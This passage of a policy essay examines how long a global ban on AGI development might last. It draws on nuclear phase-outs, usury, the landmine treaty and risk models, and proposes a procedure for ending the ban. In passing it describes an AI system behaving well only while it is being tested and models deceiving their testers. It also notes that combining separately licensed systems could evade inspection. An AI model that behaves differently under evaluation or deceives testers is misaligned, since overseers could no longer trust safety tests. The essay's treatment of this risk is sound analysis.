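| 100 times | 25 years | 1% | 122 |
| 20 times | 50 years | 1% | 126 |
| 20 times | 25 years | 0% | 108 |
| 20 times | 50 years | 0% | 216 |

The inputs are invented, but comparing the rows is useful. A disaster five times as frightening would add 42 years, and halving the speed of forgetting would add slightly more. Even if nobody forgot anything, growing benefits alone would close the gap in about 300 years.

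A war or an epidemic could end the ban much sooner by making AGI seem more valuable. In the first row, people would still give the danger 4.4 times as much weight as the benefits after 40 years. If an emergency then made AGI seem five times as useful, the benefits would seem to outweigh the danger half a lifetime early.

### Six countries that gave up nuclear power

Several democracies have renounced nuclear power, some after frightening accidents, and then reconsidered. The table shows their policies at the end of November 2026, unless an earlier date is given. It includes Taiwan because the AI industry's demand for electricity became a reason to reverse the policy there.

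| Country | Ban or phase-out | Preceding accident | Status | Main reasons for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Referendum in 1987; another in 2011 blocked a return | Chernobyl (1986), then Fukushima (2011) | Parliament passed a law for a return in September 2026 | Energy security, prices, climate targets, newer designs |
| Switzerland | Ban on new reactors, approved by voters in 2017 | Fukushima | Parliament voted to lift the ban in June 2026; voters decide on 28 February 2027 | Feared winter shortages, rising demand |
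| Belgium | Law of 2003 | None directly | Repealed in May 2025 | War in Ukraine, prices, climate targets |
| Denmark | Parliamentary resolution of 1985 | None directly | Parliament ordered a study in May 2025 | Need for a supplement to wind and solar power |
| Germany | Law of 2002, hastened in 2011 | None directly for the first law; Fukushima for the second | Last reactors closed in April 2023; an attempt to restart them failed in 2025 | Not reversed |
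| Taiwan | Government policy from 2016 | None directly, though Fukushima strengthened opposition | Voters rejected the policy in November 2026 | Power for the chip and AI industries, dependence on imported fuel |

Some of these rules came from ordinary party politics, so they are weak evidence about how long fear of a disaster lasts. Belgium's ban was part of a coalition deal with the Green party, according to S&P Global's *Belgian parliament approves new nuclear capacity, life extensions* (2025). Germany's first phase-out law also came from a government that included the Greens. Denmark's parliament adopted its rule a year before Chernobyl.

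Italy comes closest to a society that bans something after a catastrophe. About 80% of voters chose to give up nuclear power in 1987, and the last reactor closed in 1990. Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned to buy four French reactors, but in 2011, a few months after Fukushima, 93% voted against a return. *Phasing out nuclear power* (de Rougemont and Debiez, 2026), published in an anti-nuclear group's magazine, gives these figures. Fifteen years after the 2011 vote, the Senate approved a return by 81 votes to 51. Fukushima had renewed the ban when it was 24 years old and already in trouble, but an AI ban that worked would prevent the kind of accident that could renew it.

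The Italian government argues that advances in technology and safety have made the 1987 vote obsolete, as The Straits Times reports in *Italian Parliament backs Meloni's plan to restart nuclear power*. Its confidence rests partly on designs without an operating record, because it wants small modular reactors, which nobody yet operates commercially at scale in Europe. Zampano (2026), in *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, cites a poll in which 55% of Italians supported the new plants. Support was strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl, though this may be partly because younger people worry more about the climate.

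Belgium weakened its nuclear phase-out law with exceptions for over a decade before repealing it. World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear* describes how amendments in 2013 and 2015 let one reactor run ten years past its 2015 closing date. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government negotiated another ten years for the two newest reactors. Parliament later voted for repeal by 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions.

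On 15 June 2026 the Swiss lower house voted 100 to 97 to send the bill back to the government for clearer rules on financing (Fischer 2026, *National Council wants nothing to do with new nuclear power plants*). Three days later it voted 99 to 98 to keep the ban until 2035. Leading members of one party then spoke to a colleague who had abstained, and one of them later said he had pressed the wrong button. The house voted again within minutes and reversed itself. Opponents suspected undue pressure (Müller 2026, *National Council member caves in after SVP rebuke and changes his vote*) and have since collected more than 131,000 signatures to force the popular vote in February 2027.

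In Taiwan, supporters of nuclear power kept trying until a referendum gave them a clear mandate. The vote in November 2026 was the fourth on nuclear power since 2018, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán respalda en referéndum el regreso de energía nuclear* (2026). In August 2025 nearly three-quarters of voters had favoured restarting a plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The rules then changed so that referendums could be held on the same day as elections. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) reports that turnout rose from about 30% to 63%, and that the 62% who voted yes were enough for the measure to pass. A political scientist quoted in WPXI's *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* had barely seen the question mentioned during the campaign, and thought the opposition had used it mainly to bring out its own voters.

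None of these votes authorised a reactor. Italy's law calls for further decrees, Denmark's parliament asked for a study, and Taiwan's government still insists on assured safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus. The trade association sgv argues in *Referendum gegen Technologieoffenheit* that the Swiss bill creates no new plant and only removes a blanket ban on a technology. Legislators can support each step because the real decision always seems to come later. An AI ban could end the same way, through a study, then a framework for licences, then a first licence.

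Germany has held out longest against a strong campaign to reverse its nuclear phaseout, although Inayatullah (2025), in *Belgian parliament scraps nuclear phaseout plan*, cites a poll in which 55% of Germans wanted a reversal. De Rougemont and Debiez attribute Germany's persistence to public protest, the Social Democrats' refusal to retreat, and the advanced state of dismantling. Dismantling matters for an AI ban too, because a government that has kept its chips and factories can resume development as soon as it changes its mind.

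These six policies and Austria's ban of 1978 have run for a combined total of about 193 years. Three of them (in Italy, Belgium and Taiwan) have ended, a rate of about 1.6% a year. The true rate is probably lower, because the sample over-represents countries that made news by reversing their policies, but it would have to be about forty times lower to reach the 0.035% a year that a durable AI ban requires.

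### Where nuclear power differs from AGI

A country that gives up nuclear reactors can still buy nuclear electricity from abroad. Zampano notes that Italy became one of Europe's largest users of power from its neighbours' nuclear plants. Under a worldwide AI ban, no country would have a neighbour to buy from, so imports could not relieve the pressure to relax the ban. However, campaigners for AGI would have no working example to cite, whereas campaigners for nuclear power could point to French reactors that ran safely for decades.

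Nuclear power also attracts few investors. Blick's *Rösti muss zittern* puts the cost of a new Swiss plant at up to 43 billion francs. According to *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), by the opposition campaign Nein zu neuen AKW, a manager at the Swiss utility BKW called new plants unrealistic under present conditions. In Belgium, the head of the company that runs the reactors called it "unthinkable" to keep them going beyond 2035. If governments lift bans on nuclear plants when hardly any company is eager to build them, they will find it harder to keep a ban on a technology that investors badly want.

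Nuclear plants take so long to build that voters have time to change their minds. The Swiss campaigners say a new plant would take at least twenty years to deliver power, which leaves time for several elections. But a country with a million H100-equivalents still operating could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP twelve days after repealing its AI ban. After a mistaken vote on AGI, later votes might not matter, which is a reason to make the ban harder to repeal than any nuclear law.

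### Usury and the uses of an exception

Theologians weakened the medieval Church's ban on lending at interest by making exceptions, some of them for good causes. In 1515 a Church council approved charitable pawnshops that charged poor borrowers enough to cover the shops' costs.

Merchants learned to make forbidden loans by combining contracts that were each lawful. In the "triple contract", an investor bought a share in a merchant's business, paid the merchant to insure him against losing it, and sold his uncertain profits back to the merchant for a smaller fixed sum. Together, the three agreements amounted to a loan at fixed interest. The theologian Johann Eck publicly defended the arrangement in 1515. Pope Sixtus V condemned it in 1586, but later theologians continued to defend versions of it.

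An AI developer could do much the same with three licensed systems, one that plans, one that writes software and one that runs laboratory equipment. Inspectors who approved each system separately might never examine what the three could do together. Licences should therefore also cover connections between systems.

In 1545, England replaced its ban on interest with a cap of 10%. Parliament restored the ban in 1552, returned to the 10% cap in 1571, and had lowered it to 5% by 1714. The caps lasted until 1854, so a limit that lets people meet ordinary needs can apparently survive for nearly three centuries, even as governments tighten it. The MIRI draft's limit on training is also a cap. But a loan at 11% did only a little more harm than one at 10%, whereas a training run slightly over some unknown line might produce superintelligence.

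### Leaving the landmine treaty

Fear of a rival led five states to abandon another prohibition much faster. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined it, and all five border Russia, which did not join. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving because the military threat had grown. Their parliaments and Finland's voted to leave by large majorities. The withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the Baltic states, January 2026 for Finland and February 2026 for Poland.

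The threat came from a country outside the treaty, and no member had cheated. This is a strong argument against starting an AI ban that leaves out any state able to build AGI. The five governments also left at almost the same time, since each found it easier to leave with others. About 160 countries remain in the treaty, most of them far from Russia.

Finland had finished destroying its stockpile of about a million mines ten years earlier, but this did little to keep it from leaving the mine ban, because mines are cheap and simple to make. Dismantling helps a ban last only if what is destroyed is hard to rebuild, as AI chips are for now.

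### Rules for leaving and amending

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, fewer governments will sign it, and a determined state may leave anyway. A clause at least requires the state to give notice, but it also gives a frightened government a lawful way out at the most dangerous time. The Ottawa treaty has a rule that is meant to prevent this: a member stays bound if it is at war when its six months' notice ends. Ukraine was at war and so could not leave. In 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Several members objected, but their objections had no practical effect.

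Making a state that is leaving the treaty give up its AI chips at the start of its notice period would prevent a quick breakout. But a government that suspected a rival of cheating would object to disarming before it could protect itself, and would probably accept this rule only if every other member's chips were equally easy to disable.

A supermajority requirement prevents a narrow or temporary majority from repealing a ban. Belgium's 102 votes were 68% of the seats in its chamber, while the Italian bill won 58% of the senators recorded in the vote, and the Taiwanese proposal won 62% of valid votes. A two-thirds rule would have blocked the Italian and Taiwanese decisions and barely allowed the Belgian one. Austria put its ban into constitutional law in 1999, so repealing it requires two-thirds of parliament, and the ban is still in force.

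The argument against supermajorities is that they let a minority preserve a bad rule, and that opponents may find ways around the rule without repealing it. The international ban on commercial whaling, in force since 1986, can be ended only by a three-quarters vote. Japan never came near that majority, but it killed thousands of whales under a research exemption and left the whaling commission in 2019. A parliamentary majority too small to repeal an AI ban could still cut the inspectors' budget. Opponents who can't meet the threshold may also change the repeal procedure, as in Taiwan, so changing it should require the same majority as repeal.

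Delaying repeal is a milder protection. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by voting twice, with a general election in between. If each parliament had an independent 10% chance of rashly voting for repeal, the chance that two in a row would do so would be 1%. Delay won't stop a lasting change of opinion, which people who think voters should have the final word will see as an advantage. But delay could do harm if the ban itself were causing an emergency.

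Periodic renewal would make each generation argue about the ban again, which might remind people why it exists, but any renewal could fail. If a ban came up for renewal every 25 years and had a 95% chance of passing each time, it would have a 54% chance of surviving 12 renewals. The American ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" expired after ten years, in 2004, when Congress did not extend it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a 25-year term, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995 and have kept a review conference every five years. Compulsory reviews of a ban with no expiry date would keep most of the benefit of renewal.

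### Reducing the demand for repeal

With a fixed list of exceptions, developers know what they may do, and officials find it harder to weaken the ban quietly. The usury rules had no such list, and theologians kept finding new exceptions for three centuries. But nobody can foresee every useful technology, and a list that blocks an obviously harmless one will discredit the whole ban. Legislators could make new exceptions expire after ten years. They could also cap the total, so that adding an exception to a full list would require removing an old one. The cap is crude, since an exception that exceeds it may be better than one already on the list, but it would force people to compare them.

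Compensation can turn some opponents into supporters. In 2021 the German government agreed to pay energy companies about €2.4 billion for its nuclear phase-out, and the agreement ended their lawsuits. Chip makers and poorer countries might accept an AI ban more readily if they were compensated too. But the payments would have to continue for as long as the temptation to break the ban did. Ecuador offered in 2007 to leave a large oil field untouched if other countries paid it $3.6 billion. Six years later it had received about $13 million, and it gave up the plan. Over 300 years some government would surely miss a payment. Recipients would also have a reason to exaggerate their losses from the ban.

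Safe substitutes reduce demand for AGI. Most people who want AGI want things it might provide, such as cures or cheap goods, and would be content to get them from narrow AI or ordinary science. In the model above, the ban would last 108 years instead of 80 if the extra benefits of AGI stayed constant, and 216 if people also forgot half as fast. A government could therefore treat medical research as part of enforcing the ban and fund it on the same scale as inspections.

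Substitutes can fail, as Belgium found when the war in Ukraine disrupted fossil fuel supplies, and a ban will be weakest when they do. They may also become the kind of AI the ban forbids, as a medical system might if it learned to design its own experiments. Funding several narrow programs that don't share a model would reduce both risks, though it would cost more and probably slow progress.

### Signs that a ban is weakening

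Belgium made its first exceptions twelve years before the repeal, so people who knew what to look for had plenty of warning. An AI ban would probably also weaken in ways that outsiders could count.

| Sign | What to measure | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising thresholds | How far the permitted training run falls short of a dangerous one | Tests showed that the limit was too strict |
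| Growing exemptions | Share of AI chips that run exempt work | More hospitals use an approved system |
| Postponed deadlines | Number of "temporary" permissions that officials extend | A replacement is late |
| Shrinking inspection budgets | Inspectors per registered site, and the share of imitation projects they find | Fewer chips, or better tools |
| Unpunished small breaches | Share of proven breaches that lead to a penalty, by country | Most were honest mistakes |
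| Preparatory laws and studies | Money spent on planning for legal AGI | The government wants better information |

Small increases in a threshold can add up to a large one. If officials raised the training limit by 5% a year, it would be a thousand times higher after 142 years. If training methods also improved by 3% a year, a limit that started at a thousandth of the danger level would reach it in 88 years. The official limit would reflect only part of this lost safety margin, so the most useful figure to publish is the margin that remains.

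Small breaches matter most when the violator is powerful. By 2003 France and Germany had broken the European Union's limit on government deficits, and the other finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to fines. Two years later the EU loosened the rules. This did no terrible direct harm, but it showed smaller countries that the limit did not bind its main sponsors. If an American or Chinese laboratory exceeded the AI training limit by 2% and paid no penalty, other governments would similarly conclude that the limit did not bind powerful countries.

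Governments should choose these measures when they write the ban, because later officials will be tempted to pick ones that make them look good. An office that doesn't run the inspections could publish the results every year. The treaty could also make one response automatic, such as lowering the training limit whenever the margin fell below a hundredfold. A mistaken estimate of the margin would then halt useful work needlessly, so researchers would need a quick way to challenge it. The lower limit would stay in force until they won.

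## Deciding whether and when to end the ban

Rules that prevent a rash repeal can also keep a ban in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. A society that intends to keep the ban for generations therefore needs a way to recognise a good case for ending it. People who agree that nobody should now build AGI disagree about whether anybody ever should.

### Should the ban ever end?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want a strict ban but not a permanent one. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to make AI, or that a violator would succeed. They also think abstaining forever would be a poor choice even if people could manage it, because humanity's descendants deserve to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

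Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time under a ban to develop biotechnology that makes people far more intelligent. Scientists usually learn from failed attempts, but if the first superintelligence goes wrong, there might be no second attempt. They therefore want researchers so capable that they would expect a project to finish on time and within budget only when it really would. This plan for ending the ban depends on another controversial technology. If it worked only on embryos, each improved generation would need about 25 years to grow up and train. Some of the enhanced people might also use their intelligence to break the ban.

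Aguirre has said that people should perhaps never build such systems, but most of his reasons concern the present. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that no existing institution could develop AGI without inviting an attack, because rivals would fear either an uncontrolled system or the owner of a controlled one. That objection might not hold in a more peaceful world. But better engineering would not answer his other objection, that a world full of powerful, independent AI systems would no longer be ours, even if it was a good place to live.

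Toby Ord wants a "moratorium", by which he means a ban without an end date (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin 2026). He prefers this to a "pause", which he says implies that development will resume automatically. Under a moratorium, society would first have to find a compelling case for going ahead.

### What people would give up

Some people expect a world without AGI to decline or die out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that the alternative to making AGI go well was to wait for an asteroid. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated that without AI, the chance of death or severe decline over the next century was more than 50%, and that the chance of AI destroying the world was about 20%.

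Heninger quotes both in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* and disagrees. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would not finish any nuclear plant started after that year until 2023. The listener might well have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state, since officials had recently forecast that nuclear power would supply over half the country's electricity by 2000. Instead, regulation made new plants uneconomic, nuclear power supplied about a fifth of electricity, and the economy kept growing through other industries. Heninger expects a world without AGI to be similarly ordinary. Progress would be slow and uneven, but the typical person would probably be much richer in a century.

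He also compares the fears with Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, about 1 in 30 for biological threats and 1 in a million for asteroids. He adds that AI might increase the biological danger instead of reducing it.

The nuclear comparison is good evidence that a society can give up one promising industry without ruin. It is weaker evidence of how much a society would lose by giving up AGI, because coal and gas could replace nuclear electricity but nothing obvious would replace AGI. A commenter also disputes one of Heninger's other examples, atomic gardening, which uses radiation to create new plant varieties. The commenter says that most Texas grapefruit and California rice come from such varieties, and that the method stayed minor because it takes a lot of labour and nearly all the mutations are useless. Dropping the example would weaken the essay only slightly, because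 its argument relies mainly on nuclear power.

But an ordinary world is one in which about 170,000 people die every day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from that figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it increases life expectancy when

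(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medicine. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Some supporters of a ban accept that the potential benefits of superintelligence are large. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might bring otherwise impossible abundance.

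*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people now alive. When a reader questioned this, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue it was the correct standard. In 2003 he showed that even very long delays that made extinction less likely could be worthwhile for someone who counts all future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

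Ord calculates that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War caused, even without counting future generations. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so 80 million deaths is about 16 months' worth. Someone who counts only living people, and believes that AGI would end nearly all deaths, might therefore accept a 1% risk of extinction to avoid a two-year delay. They would not accept it if they also counted the people who would never be born.

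### When another decade of waiting helps

A government that wants to protect humanity's survival can compare the risk of waiting with the risk of going ahead. Each year of waiting carries a risk that a secret project will succeed, and a risk of other catastrophes that AGI might have prevented. Going ahead carries the risk that an authorised project will end in catastrophe. Waiting another decade makes survival more likely if research lowers the project's risk by more than the risk that builds up in those ten years. Binder (2021) derived much the same rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

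Suppose secret development has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and engineered diseases have a 0.03% chance (roughly Ord's estimate spread over a century). An authorised project today would have a 20% chance of causing one, and research halves that chance every ten years. For simplicity, all catastrophes count as equally bad, and a successful project ends the other dangers.

| Years of waiting | Catastrophe while waiting | Risk of the project | Chance of surviving both |
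|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 10% | 88.8% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 5% | 92.6% |
| 30 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 93.8% |
| 40 | 5.1% | 1.25% | 93.7% |
| 50 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 93.1% |
| 100 | 12.2% | 0.02% | 87.8% |

The best time to start is after about 34 years. Starting ten years earlier or later than that is less than one percentage point worse, while starting immediately is nearly 14 points worse. The first decade of waiting adds almost nine points, the third adds about one, and the fourth adds nothing. Waiting a century is slightly worse than waiting ten years.

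More generally, let *P* be the project's risk today, *h* the yearly risk while waiting, and *k* the rate at which research reduces the project's risk (0.069 if it halves every ten years). The best wait is

ln(*P* × (*h* + *k*) ÷ *h*) ÷ *k* years,

or no wait at all if this is negative.

| Project's risk today | Halves every | Yearly risk while waiting | Best wait | Project's risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
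| 20% | 10 years | 0.13% | 34 years | 1.8% |
| 50% | 10 years | 0.13% | 48 years | 1.8% |
| 20% | 50 years | 0.13% | 61 years | 8.6% |
| 20% | 10 years | 0.8% | 10 years | 10% |
| 20% | 50 years | 0.8% | None | 20% |

Alexander's estimate of 50% a century, combined with the risk of secret development, comes to about 0.8% a year. The ban should be short if he is right, but it can last for decades if Heninger is. The last row is the worst because research is too slow to justify the danger of waiting for it, and the government would have to accept a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

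These examples assume that a ban stays equally hard to break. If the risk from secret projects started at 0.1% and doubled every 20 years as methods improved, the best wait in the first row would fall from 34 years to about 24.

If research did nothing to lower the project's risk, starting at once would be best under the formula, since waiting would only add danger. But the formula measures the chance of surviving indefinitely. At a yearly risk of 0.13%, a society that kept the ban would have a better than 80% chance of surviving the next 170 years. The model's strongest case for a permanent ban is that people who cared mainly about their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren would then do better to keep it.

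The same inputs give a very different answer in Bostrom's model, because he counts each person's death as a loss that AGI might have prevented. He sets the yearly risk of death at 2.5%, which gives people an average of 40 years left. Under his formula, if the project risk is 20% and halves every decade, it is best to launch immediately. If the risk starts at 50%, it is best to wait about ten years and then launch with a 26% chance of killing everyone. But 2.5% is well above today's death rate of about 0.8%, which is low because so many people are young. At that rate, the best wait would be about 11 years even with a project risk of 20%. Better ordinary medicine would also lengthen the wait. In Bostrom's own example, if deaths from ageing were about to fall by 90%, living people would lose less by waiting 50 years than they do now by waiting ten.

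Nobody knows any of these inputs to within a factor of ten, so no government should use them to set a date for ending the ban. They are more useful for deciding what to measure. If the estimated risk of an authorised project hasn't fallen for 20 years, waiting longer without changing the research probably won't help, and the government should fund different research or admit that it intends the ban to be permanent.

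### Conditions for lifting the restrictions

The table lists the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for ending their proposed halt. For each one, it adds possible evidence and a reason for caution.

| Possible condition | Evidence that would support it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| An alignment field with years of solved problems | Methods keep working on models their inventors never saw | The problems may have been easier than the real one |
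| Consensus that the methods work on superintelligence | Agreement among critics as well as supporters | Doubters may have left the field |
| Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of models | Years without a serious theft of weights | Thieves may not have tried very hard |
| A development project under worldwide monitoring | Rival governments' inspectors work inside it | The host country could seize it |
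| Plans for unemployment, concentrated power and unstable relations between states | Laws and institutions already in operation | Their first real test comes after the decision |

Leaders could treat the problems in the last row as optional, but Scher and colleagues expect leaders to want years to work on them even if someone solved alignment quickly. Even a deliberate slowdown might be hard on workers. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview about "Plan A", a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development by agreement and keep each step reversible. Under that plan, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

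### Can anyone show that an unbuilt system is safe?

Researchers can test weaker systems and study how they work, but the results may not carry over to stronger ones. Reed (2026) reports that one safety researcher expects AI to change sharply in character as it passes human intelligence. He thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Aguirre adds that developers can make AI more capable without understanding it any better, whereas building a better aircraft requires a better understanding of flight.

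Tests of the finished system would be only slightly more informative. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 10% chance of failing each test, and a system with a 20% chance of causing one has a 20% chance of failing. If those chances stayed the same from test to test, the safer system would pass ten tests in a row 35% of the time and the other 11% of the time, so the safer system would be only about three times as likely to pass all ten. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. A system that recognised the tests could also behave well until they were over.

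Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety in the months after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it, because researchers could then work on the real system. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly. The halt in the MIRI draft would come before anyone had an AGI to study.

Some companies hope that early AGI systems could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems may not be capable enough, that more capable ones would be more dangerous, and that either might be misaligned. If an AGI caused the disaster and investigators kept a sealed copy, that copy could be the best evidence available, though it could be stolen.

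So nobody could prove beforehand that an AGI was safe. At best, researchers could predict in detail how the next, slightly stronger system would behave, build it under guard, and see whether they were right. A long series of correct predictions would be real evidence, but the final step to AGI would still go beyond the systems they had tested.

### Who should decide

Specialists can best estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to say how much risk everyone else should accept. In the first row of the table of best waits, the project goes ahead at a risk of 1.8%, which is about 150 million expected deaths by Ord's arithmetic. Many people would refuse that risk regardless of the formula's result.

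Ord thinks that neither Silicon Valley nor the West should decide before most of the world has seriously considered the question. He also thinks that building superintelligence would be extremely hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. Under the MIRI draft, the council could change the rules without asking anyone else, so at first the United States and China could end the ban on their own.

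A worldwide vote would also divide people by age, health and wealth. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, who have more to lose. People not yet born would have no vote, although they have the most at stake.

One workable arrangement would require two approvals to end the ban. A scientific panel that included the project's strongest critics would have to find the risk below a published ceiling. Governments representing a large majority of the world's people would then have to accept that risk, preferably after national referendums. The panel's members should have no financial interest in the project. Suitable members would be hard to find after a long ban, because most people who had spent their careers on alignment would be people who hoped to see AGI built.

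### A cautious procedure

The procedure below assumes that the ban has mostly held and that the conditions above seem to be met.

1. *Publish the comparison.* Every ten years, an independent office would estimate the risks of waiting and of an authorised project, and explain any change since the last report.

2. *Open one project.* Several rival governments would run it jointly at a single guarded site. The ban would continue to bind everyone else, because lifting it for all developers at once would start a race. Ord warns that many developers might otherwise gather just below the legal limit, ready to rush forward when it rose.

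3. *Raise the limit in small steps.* Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP by threefold increases would take seven steps, or 14 years at two years each. Before each step, researchers would publish their predictions of what the new model could do and how it would behave.

4. *Make stopping the default.* The limit would return to its previous level unless the governments voted to continue. A serious wrong prediction, a theft or an attempt by a model to deceive its testers would halt the project automatically.

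5. *Vote again before AGI, and again before its release.* These would be different decisions. A government might reasonably allow a sealed system for research and still refuse to let it run anything outside.

Small steps make surprises less likely but can't rule them out, since a new method could produce a large jump within a step. The project would also train a new generation of experts and create new model weights that could be stolen. A society that had dismantled its chip industry would first have to rebuild part of it, which would give opponents plenty of time to object.

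### Ending too early and never ending

A society that ends the ban too early may never get another chance to decide. Keeping it too long also does harm, because people who die in the meantime might have lived had it ended sooner, but the society can still end it later. This difference justifies requiring much stronger evidence for lifting the ban than for extending it, especially while research is still reducing the risk.

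But the same reasoning can justify one more decade every time. Bostrom describes how a "permaban" could arise without anyone choosing it. If the people in charge are always healthy adults who can wait, each group will leave the decision to successors who feel the same. He thinks this is most likely under a tightly enforced global agreement, because no country outside it would continue the work and force a decision.

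Every generation can also make the opposite mistake. If people consider only those alive at the time, they will always find that the living have a few decades left and that AGI might extend their lives, no matter how many earlier generations decided to wait. A stable policy therefore has to give some weight to people who haven't been born yet.

The ten-yearly report could guard against endless postponement. If two reports in a row found that waiting another decade would increase the total risk, governments would have to vote on whether to open the project. They could still refuse, or even declare the ban permanent, but they would have to do so openly and give their reasons. A permanent ban would still be risky because, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that every ban eventually fails, the first successful violator would choose when and how it ended.
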